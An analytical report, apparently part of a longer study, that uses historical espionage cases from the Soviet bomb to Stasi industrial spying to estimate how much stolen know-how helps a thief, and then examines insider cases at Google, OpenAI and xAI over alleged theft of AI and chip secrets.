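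The committee thought the enrichment secrets deserved more attention. The United States had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, before finding that gaseous diffusion was far better than the other two. Anyone who knew this in advance could skip the others. But the Soviet Union made only partial use of this knowledge. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, it pursued every path at once, as the Americans had, because Stalin wanted the bomb as quickly as possible.

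Holloway also stresses the expertise the Soviet Union already had. It had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s, and by 1941 two of them had independently estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Even so, early intelligence went unused. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, didn't see it for about a year. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

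Secrecy and distrust also made Fuchs's material less useful. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his staff where his information came from, and many of them believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. The designers checked everything themselves because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. They still copied the American plutonium design for their first bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949.

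People on both sides later estimated how much time the spies had saved. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper article on Papers Past, reports that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) cites Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist on the project, who pointed out that his colleagues still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. In History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, reports that Soviet scientists freely admitted that intelligence had kept them off false trails, but said it had left many questions unanswered.

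| Source | Whose information | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, in Papers Past | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Fuchs and three others | At least 18 months |
| Flerov, in Salon | Fuchs and other spies | 1 to 2 years at most |
| Recent estimate in History Today | Fuchs | 6 months to 2 years |

The American officials had just lost their nuclear monopoly and had reason to overstate how much the theft helped, while the Soviet physicist was defending his colleagues' reputation and had reason to understate it. Their agreement therefore makes the figure more believable. The Soviet crash programme took four years from August 1945. If it would otherwise have taken between four and a half and six years, the theft shortened it by 11 to 33 per cent.

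Assuming that the Soviet Union was hopelessly backward can produce much larger estimates of the time saved. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast of a Soviet bomb in about 1951, which would mean the theft saved two years at most. But Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the main wartime laboratories, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. Anyone who believed him would have credited the spies with saving 20 years.

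*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time spying saved, because the Soviet scientists repeated the work. It adds that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Holloway reports that a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and that Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That one find may therefore have saved as much time at that stage as years of spying saved over the whole project.

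Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb may even have done harm. In 1948 he passed on an early American concept that was mistaken. He had left Los Alamos before anyone there discovered the mistake. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study such a weapon and gave the intelligence to only one. According to The New York Review of Books, the group without it checked the other's calculations and concluded that the design wouldn't work. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, then proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953. A thief who takes unfinished AI research could also inherit the victim's errors.

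Los Alamos security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies, as Wellerstein notes. American codebreakers eventually deciphered wartime Soviet messages, and a memorandum by the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) dates the identification of Fuchs to August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says that he had been spying since 1942 and confessed about a month after an interrogator confronted him in December 1949. Ted Hall, another Los Alamos spy, never faced charges, although by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done. The public learned of a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only through reports such as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), more than 70 years after he had stopped spying.

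### The same centrifuges in Pakistan and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. His job included translating design documents. At the end of 1975 he went home with copied drawings and a list of the firms that made the parts. The list mattered a great deal because Pakistan could use it to buy parts it couldn't yet make.

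Pakistan already had nuclear scientists, money and a government determined to build a bomb. It still took about a decade to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. Historians don't agree on how much time the stolen centrifuge designs saved, but Urenco's engineers had needed many years to develop a centrifuge from scratch, and Pakistan had far less industry.

While Khan was still in the Netherlands, a colleague became suspicious of him, and the Dutch security service watched him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan continue so that it could follow his contacts. The theft became widely known only in 1979. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

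Khan later sold the technology, and his customers got equipment as well as drawings. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that Libya had received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, along with parts for 200 more. Libya also ordered 10,000 of a better model and acquired documents on bomb design. By 2002 it had finished assembling one chain of nine machines. It never enriched any uranium, and it told inspectors it had nobody who could assess the bomb documents. American and British intelligence had been tracking Khan's network, and in October 2003 officials seized a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya gave up the programme two months later.

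Iran falls between the two. It obtained centrifuge drawings in 1987 and first enriched uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006, although a diplomatic suspension caused part of the delay. Politics and money differed across the three countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skill. But Libya received the most complete package and achieved the least with it, which is hard to explain if it mainly lacked designs and parts.

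### Tacit knowledge and its critics

Libya's failure fits an argument that the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made about bomb designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on interviews with designers and on the history of how the weapons spread. They defined explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). They thought some tacit knowledge might be impossible to write down.

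MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb. Later engineers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent some of their predecessors' know-how.

Some of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, where, the two sociologists recalled in an article for The Independent, the physicists had expected the difficulty to lie in producing uranium and plutonium. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Further evidence is that the Soviet Union took about as long to build a bomb as the Americans had, even though it had a detailed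 description of one that worked.

The Soviet timetable is weak support, though, because a lack of design skill didn't hold the project back. Holloway says technical problems shut the Soviet Union's first plutonium reactor for a year, and the country was short of uranium from the start. It had also just come through a devastating war. A nation with equally skilled designers but the same mines and factories might have taken nearly as long.

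Britain also fits the theory poorly. Its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and brought home experience that documents leave out. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952, so it took longer than the Soviet Union, which had spies' reports but no staff from Los Alamos. The Soviet project had more than 600,000 people by 1951, counting miners and construction workers, and that scale seems to have made up for a good deal of missing experience.

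The critics' best evidence comes from an American experiment. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. But nobody built it, so the experiment tested only the work that can be done on paper. Experienced weapons designers also predicted, on request, the results of tests the participants proposed.

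Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb. Most of the items are materials, factories, money, trained specialists and institutions able to run a large project. A lack of tacit knowledge delayed the well-equipped programmes but didn't stop any of them. It was a much greater obstacle for Libya, which had few people who could acquire the missing skill by trial and error.

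### Turbine software at Sinovel

A company may need much less skill to use stolen software. American Superconductor (AMSC) made control systems for wind turbines, and the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel was by far its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries. According to the US Justice Department, Sinovel had recruited an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the source code for the turbine controls and adapted it so that Sinovel could use it without AMSC.

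Sinovel already had everything else it needed, including the turbines and a large stock of AMSC's electrical parts, so it could use the stolen code within months. The theft mainly saved it money. Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy over $700 million more.

AMSC discovered the theft in June 2011, when its engineers tested a Sinovel turbine in China and found it running software they hadn't released. The engineer responsible confessed in Austria that year, and an American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The Justice Department put AMSC's losses at more than $1 billion in stock-market value and almost 700 jobs. Sinovel's sales also collapsed after 2011, largely for reasons unrelated to the theft, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020.

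AMSC discovered the theft only because its staff could examine one of the thief's turbines and read its software, which they knew line by line. An AI company can't inspect a rival's training code this way, and it can query a rival's model only if the rival makes it available.

### Memory chips and the supply of equipment

The South Korean case against former Samsung employees is closer to the theft of a training recipe. Making a memory chip takes hundreds of steps, each with its own temperatures, gases and timings, and finding the right combination is slow and expensive. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people with passing Samsung's process for an advanced generation of memory chips to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. They said Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing the process, and that a departing researcher had copied hundreds of the steps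 into a notebook by hand.

In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in an earlier case about secrets passed to CXMT. The December charges are allegations, but if they are correct, they show that a thief of know-how may need to carry very little, so monitoring file transfers can miss the theft altogether.

The stolen steps don't seem to have produced quick results. Prosecutors said CXMT adapted the process to its own equipment, tested it, and began mass production with it in 2023, about seven years after the first theft. CXMT also had legitimate sources, including a large archive of documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, and it hired experienced Korean engineers. It is therefore impossible to say how much of its progress came from the notebook.

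Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese company founded in 2016, is an example of a recipient that lost access to equipment. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop memory technology. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory manufacturer, and some brought Micron's files with them. Micron complained, and Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in 2017.

In October 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Engineers from the equipment makers left its new factory, UMC suspended the joint work, and Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. But in February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors hadn't proved their case.

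The ban thus damaged the company more than five years before the court acquitted it. CXMT could still buy much of its foreign equipment in those years, and it grew into a major producer. The difference suggests that the supply of machines mattered more than which company held better secrets, though comparing two companies is not a controlled experiment.

### Twenty years of Stasi intelligence

Famous cases are a poor sample of espionage, since most became famous because the thief succeeded or somebody was caught. The archives of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, are much closer to a complete record. Its foreign intelligence branch kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West delivered. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used the database's 189,725 entries, which run from 1968 to 1989, to estimate how much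 this spying helped East German industry.

Stasi staff had labelled every item with keywords, such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". The two economists matched the most common keywords to 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics, three times as many as chemicals, the next most common subject. For each industry in East and West Germany, the economists then calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much the industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

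They tested whether the productivity gap narrowed more in industries that had recently received more intelligence. They compared the intelligence each industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its gap over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries in a given year, the initial size of the gap, and patent applications, used as a measure of ordinary research. An increase in intelligence of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

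The Stasi might have sent its spies where it already expected industry to catch up, which would make them look more useful than they were. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked only at changes in intelligence that the Stasi probably hadn't planned. One version relied on informants already in place in 1970, and another on what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which received none of the intelligence, and found no overall link between the intelligence and those countries' productivity relative to West Germany's.

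The effect on the whole economy was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and the 2017 paper implies that without espionage it would have been about 3.1 times as productive, making the ratio of East to West German productivity roughly 6 per cent lower. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the published version of the study, puts the figure at 13.3 per cent. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of another draft, reports that the gap would have been 9.5 per cent bigger without espionage. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on choices the economists made between drafts.

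East Germany fell further behind West Germany in computers and electronics, even though this fast-changing industry received more stolen information than any other. West German firms in the industry were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without the spying. In 1986 the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, then close to the state of the art. Informants delivered chip technology and a sample in 1988, by which time Western and Japanese companies were already working on the next generations.

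Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. From 1980 Stasi staff graded much of what arrived, and they rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the "average" items, which made up two thirds of the total, had no measurable effect. Some items rated as poor also seemed to help, but the overall pattern suggests that the number of files stolen is a bad measure of the damage from a theft.

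Intelligence also helped most where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, a given amount of intelligence narrowed the gap about 12 times as much as in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received.

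The stolen information partly replaced East Germany's own research, and industries that received more of it later applied for fewer patents. In the economists' simulation, this loss cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, since productivity rose on balance and the spying was cheap. The Soviet Union may have done worse, as its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

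### What the victims lost

East and West German firms sold mostly to different customers, so the spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, but modern competitors share the same markets. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from companies, mainly American ones, and attributed 79 per cent of them to China. They compared each victim with other firms in its industry before and after the theft. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than the comparison suggests they would have been without the theft.

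In 38 of the 164 cases, the thief failed to deliver anything, usually because somebody noticed in time. The companies targeted in those cases suffered no measurable loss, which suggests that the damage in the other cases came from the theft itself and not from thieves picking companies already heading for decline.

Chinese manufacturers gained less than American manufacturers lost. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 per cent over ten years, but Chinese exports had no net rise. Export figures leave out sales inside China, where Sinovel sold most of its turbines. They also can't show whether a particular company benefited, and Kao and Tadepalli could rarely identify one with public accounts.

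A loss of 40 per cent is surprisingly large for big firms with many products, and the sample includes only detected and publicised thefts, which may well be the most serious. The differences between industries are more informative for AI. Revenue fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest this is because a secret in a fast-moving industry would soon have become obsolete anyway. AI is among the fastest-moving industries, so on this evidence the theft of a single method should do its owner less lasting harm than the theft of a paint formula.

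### How far the comparison with AI holds

Know-how was of little use to the Soviet Union without uranium, or to Jinhua without foreign machines. An AI thief similarly needs chips, but may be able to rent them in another country over the internet, whereas Jinhua had no comparable way to rent a chip factory.

East Germany's weakest industries lacked the skill to use what the Stasi stole and gained almost nothing from it. This corrects the earlier illustration of what a training recipe is worth, in which the thief furthest behind gained the most. A developer two years behind might get much less than a ninefold increase in effective compute from a complete recipe, while one only a few months behind might get nearly all of its smaller potential gain.

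Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than it did at Los Alamos. A bomb designer who misread a drawing might not learn of the mistake until a test, and a reactor needed months to make the plutonium for one. Someone with stolen training code can run it on a small model and see within hours whether the loss falls. AI agents can also supply much of the routine engineering skill that a description leaves out, as the rebuilding experiments showed. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge applies better to the judgement needed to manage a very large training run.

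Software can also be copied exactly. Soviet engineers had to make metal and explosive parts from a description, and CXMT had to adapt Samsung's steps to different machines, but a copy of AMSC's code was identical to the original. Infrastructure code and data pipelines can be copied the same way, although a thief with different chips would have to change some of the code. The weapons cases may therefore overstate how long a competent AI company would need to start using stolen material.

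None of these cases involved anything much like model weights. The nearest equivalent is a finished product, such as the one-megabit chip that an informant delivered to the Stasi. East German engineers could study the chip, but they had only one and lacked the factory skills to make another. If it had been like a weight file, they could have run copies on every suitable machine they had, without learning how the original was made.

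## Insiders accused of taking AI secrets

The best-known American court cases over theft of AI know-how concern insiders, people whose companies had already given them access. The fullest evidence comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The other cases involve an OpenAI engineer, three Silicon Valley chip engineers and a former xAI employee. Most of what is known about those cases comes from prosecutors or employers and remains allegation.

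### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into one computer for training AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and a network card for moving data quickly between machines. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and the software that coordinates thousands of them as a supercomputer.

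Much of this is infrastructure know-how, although the chip designs are closer to a chipmaker's trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The list includes no model weights, data mixes or training recipes.

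Ding also seems to have taken descriptions of the software, not the software itself. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reports that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into his own notes and later uploaded the notes to a personal account. The speedrun experiments suggest that working code might have been more useful to a rival than Ding's notes.

Counting all the files taken would exaggerate the theft of trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the engineer took 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents, or 8 per cent, contained trade secrets.

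The Wire China reports that Ding spoke in May 2022 to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer, and began uploading Google's files the same month. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 that allegedly contained secrets, and Rongshu had offered him the job.

His lawyers argued that he had kept the notes to remember his own work, and that many Silicon Valley engineers plan a company while still working for someone else. They also disputed that the documents were secret. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury rejected the argument, but if the figure is right, far more people had access than the 1,000 or so Dean assumed could see a leading AI developer's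 algorithmic insights. Large companies may protect infrastructure documents much less strictly than research on new models because so many engineers need them.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff first noticed Ding's uploads in early December 2023, about 18 months after they began. They found that he had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about other employees, so Google suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case.

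Fuller didn't know that Ding had already uploaded some 14,000 pages, or that he was running his own company, Zhisuan. In November Ding had presented the company on stage in Beijing to potential investors. On 29 December someone told Google about his activities there. Investigators then went through the activity logs from his work laptop, found hundreds of uploads and alerted the FBI within days. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024.

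Google therefore had evidence of the theft in its logs for a year and a half but didn't look for it until it had another reason to suspect Ding. Its monitoring flagged 66 files, but the investigator accepted Ding's signed promise. By then Ding had moved the secrets to his own computer or was about to, since the Justice Department dates that download to less than two weeks before he resigned in December. If he had kept his new company secret, he might have left with everything and Google might never have found out.

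### The conviction and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding twice for each, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. After an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

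In June, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft verdicts against Ding stand. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, less than seven months after Ding was convicted of them.

Chhabria's main doubt was whether Ding's interest in the Chinese government in autumn 2023 showed what he had intended months earlier. The uploads that prosecutors treated as the theft had ended in April, but their evidence of that interest was that he applied to a state-sponsored talent recruitment programme and sought business from state-controlled organisations in the autumn. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap".

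Prosecutors answered that Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after those contacts began. Chhabria doubted that this was a new theft, because Ding was only moving material he had already stolen. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria also faulted prosecutors for never presenting the download to the jury as a theft.

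Even the later evidence didn't persuade Judge Chhabria that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding planned to give it any secrets. At most, by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

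On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports it as $25,000.

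The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

### Whether Ding's company built anything

On one slide for investors, Ding claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. On another, he proposed to copy and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. He also listed partners and prospective customers, including a state-owned supercomputer maker.

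Ding incorporated Zhisuan, the company behind these claims, in October 2023, about three months before the FBI searched his home. He hired two full-time employees and one part-time. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, took a 7 per cent stake, for which it normally paid $300,000. Ding had sent MiraclePlus a product video, but prosecutors said the technology in it was Google's. Reports of the trial describe pitches, partnerships and this video, but no working system that Zhisuan had built.

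Prosecutors also didn't show that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or even opened the notes after uploading them, The Wire China reports. They argued instead that Google's documents spared him much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government. A company could have saved that work by using the documents, but nobody at the trial showed that Zhisuan had done so.

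Some of Ding's rejections suggest that the saving might have been hard to achieve. In April 2023, after finishing nearly all the uploads, he and Rongshu's chairman sought $5 million to $8 million for a similar project. One investor, Sinovation Ventures, turned them down because the pitch left out many technical points and didn't explain in enough depth how they would build the system. Ding may have been holding back what he knew. If he wasn't, he failed to convince a specialist that the plan would work, even with Google's documents and four years of experience at the company.

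Another company had told Ding's recruiter that Google built most of its infrastructure for itself, so its employees might struggle elsewhere. Google's documents would also be hard to use elsewhere, for the same reason. A Chinese start-up couldn't buy Google's chips, so it would have had to adapt the software designs to Nvidia or Chinese chips. That would have taken time, equipment and skilled engineers, which CXMT also needed to use Samsung's manufacturing steps. A large Chinese cloud company or chip designer might have got much more from the same documents.

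Ding himself may have been as useful to a new employer as the files. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. In fact, former employees may not pass on trade secrets even from memory, though much of an engineer's skill does go with him when he leaves.

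The US government has nevertheless acted against Zhisuan as well as Ding. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on the company, MiraclePlus and three related entities. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. That wording could apply to a company that took part in theft without benefiting, so it isn't a finding that Zhisuan gained anything. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing secrets.

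### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked there since 2025, of planting it. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking the place where the recorder had been.

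The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign government. They didn't explain in the original complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover the conversations he is accused of recording. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, says that these include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September,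 and that many contain discussions of what prosecutors think may be trade secrets.

If prosecutors are right, the recording went on longer than OpenAI's discovery suggests, and some of it went unnoticed. The company said the device had been in place for only a few days, but the audio files come from throughout the month. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan left a bag containing another recorder in the building.

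The case resembles the overheard phone call that worried RAND's workshop participants. At 150 words a minute, an hour of conversation is 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. That is five times the size of the ten most valuable kilobytes that Dean assumed a company produces in a month. Most of any meeting is worth nothing to a rival, but executives might mention which experiments had worked or when the next model would be ready. Anthropic removed information of roughly this kind from METR's published assessment.

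In a November motion for Alfozan's release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. Both statements could be true, since prosecutors may already have had the recordings and may still be trying to establish what is in them.

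Much of the court argument over the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case has been about whether he would flee. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October, but on 24 November approved his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor.

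The next day, prosecutors asked the court to detain him again. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they cited extensive communications with Saudi officials as a reason he might leave the country, and that the court set a hearing for 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

These contacts are relevant to whether he might flee, but they don't prove why he made any recordings. In October, prosecutors left open that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. Ding's case is a reason for caution, because a judge found that prosecutors had read too much into Ding's hopes of doing business with a government.

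### Photographs of computer screens

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali for allegedly stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. The secrets concerned mobile processor security and cryptography, so the case involves chip know-how rather than the means of training AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the defendants sent some material to Iran.

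Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. By then, prosecutors say, she had transferred hundreds of files to an outside communications service. She signed a statement that she hadn't shared confidential information with anyone outside Google, and Ding signed his own statement four months later.

Prosecutors allege that she and Khosravi then switched methods and, over several months, photographed hundreds of screens showing information from Google and from Khosravi's employer. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer. If this is true, Google's discovery stopped her from taking more of its files but not from keeping and copying what she already had. Khosravi's employer also remained exposed, because the photographs didn't have to pass through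 its network.

### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took its complaints to the civil courts. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned the previous month after accepting a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal storage system shortly before leaving. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying about two weeks later in a review of its security logs, and Li admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files.

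In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from work on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues, without deciding whether the allegations are true. It also addresses the risk that an engineer may remember what was in the files, which returning them wouldn't remove.

xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering work. The evidence on how quickly rivals catch up makes the claim of years doubtful, especially for OpenAI, which was already at the frontier. Individual methods could still have been valuable to it.

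Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring Li and other employees to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for setting up data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used anything they took.

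This gap is likely to recur in disputes between AI companies. An employer can check its own logs to see what a departing engineer copied, but it can't see what happens inside the company that hires the engineer. A judge can order the new employer to hand over documents, but usually only after the former employer has made a plausible case.

More such suits are likely. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that companies are filing them because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is limited. An increase in lawsuits could therefore mean that companies have become quicker to sue, even if employees are taking no more than before.

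### Thefts that never reach a court

All the accused worked for the company whose secrets they allegedly took, and none had to break into its network from outside. Several also had plans for another job or business.

| Accused | Material | How the employer found out | Possible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted of theft) | Documents on chips, networks and cluster software | An alert about 66 files, then a tip | His own start-up |
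| Alfozan (awaiting trial) | Recorded conversations | OpenAI found a recorder | Himself, a foreign government or both, according to prosecutors |
| The Ghandalis and Khosravi (indicted) | Files and photographs on processor security | Google's security systems | Unclear |
| Li (sued by xAI) | Files about Grok | A review of logs | OpenAI, according to xAI |

In none of these cases was anyone accused of taking a frontier model's weights. That fits the earlier reasoning that companies would usually prefer know-how, but it could also mean that few employees can copy weights, or that anyone who did went unnoticed. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

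The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the total number of thefts. Four known cases imply about four hidden ones if companies discover and publicise half of all insider thefts, but 36 if they discover and publicise one in ten. The court cases neither confirm nor contradict Dean's assumption about staff passing on secrets, because a source who kept quiet and sent small amounts of text would probably not appear in them.

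The thieves who appear in court cases are likely to be the careless ones. Ding advertised his connection with Google from a stage, and anyone in the room could have found the recorder at OpenAI. Professional spies would try to avoid such mistakes. Judging the typical thief by these cases would therefore make theft look clumsier, and perhaps more commercial, than it is.

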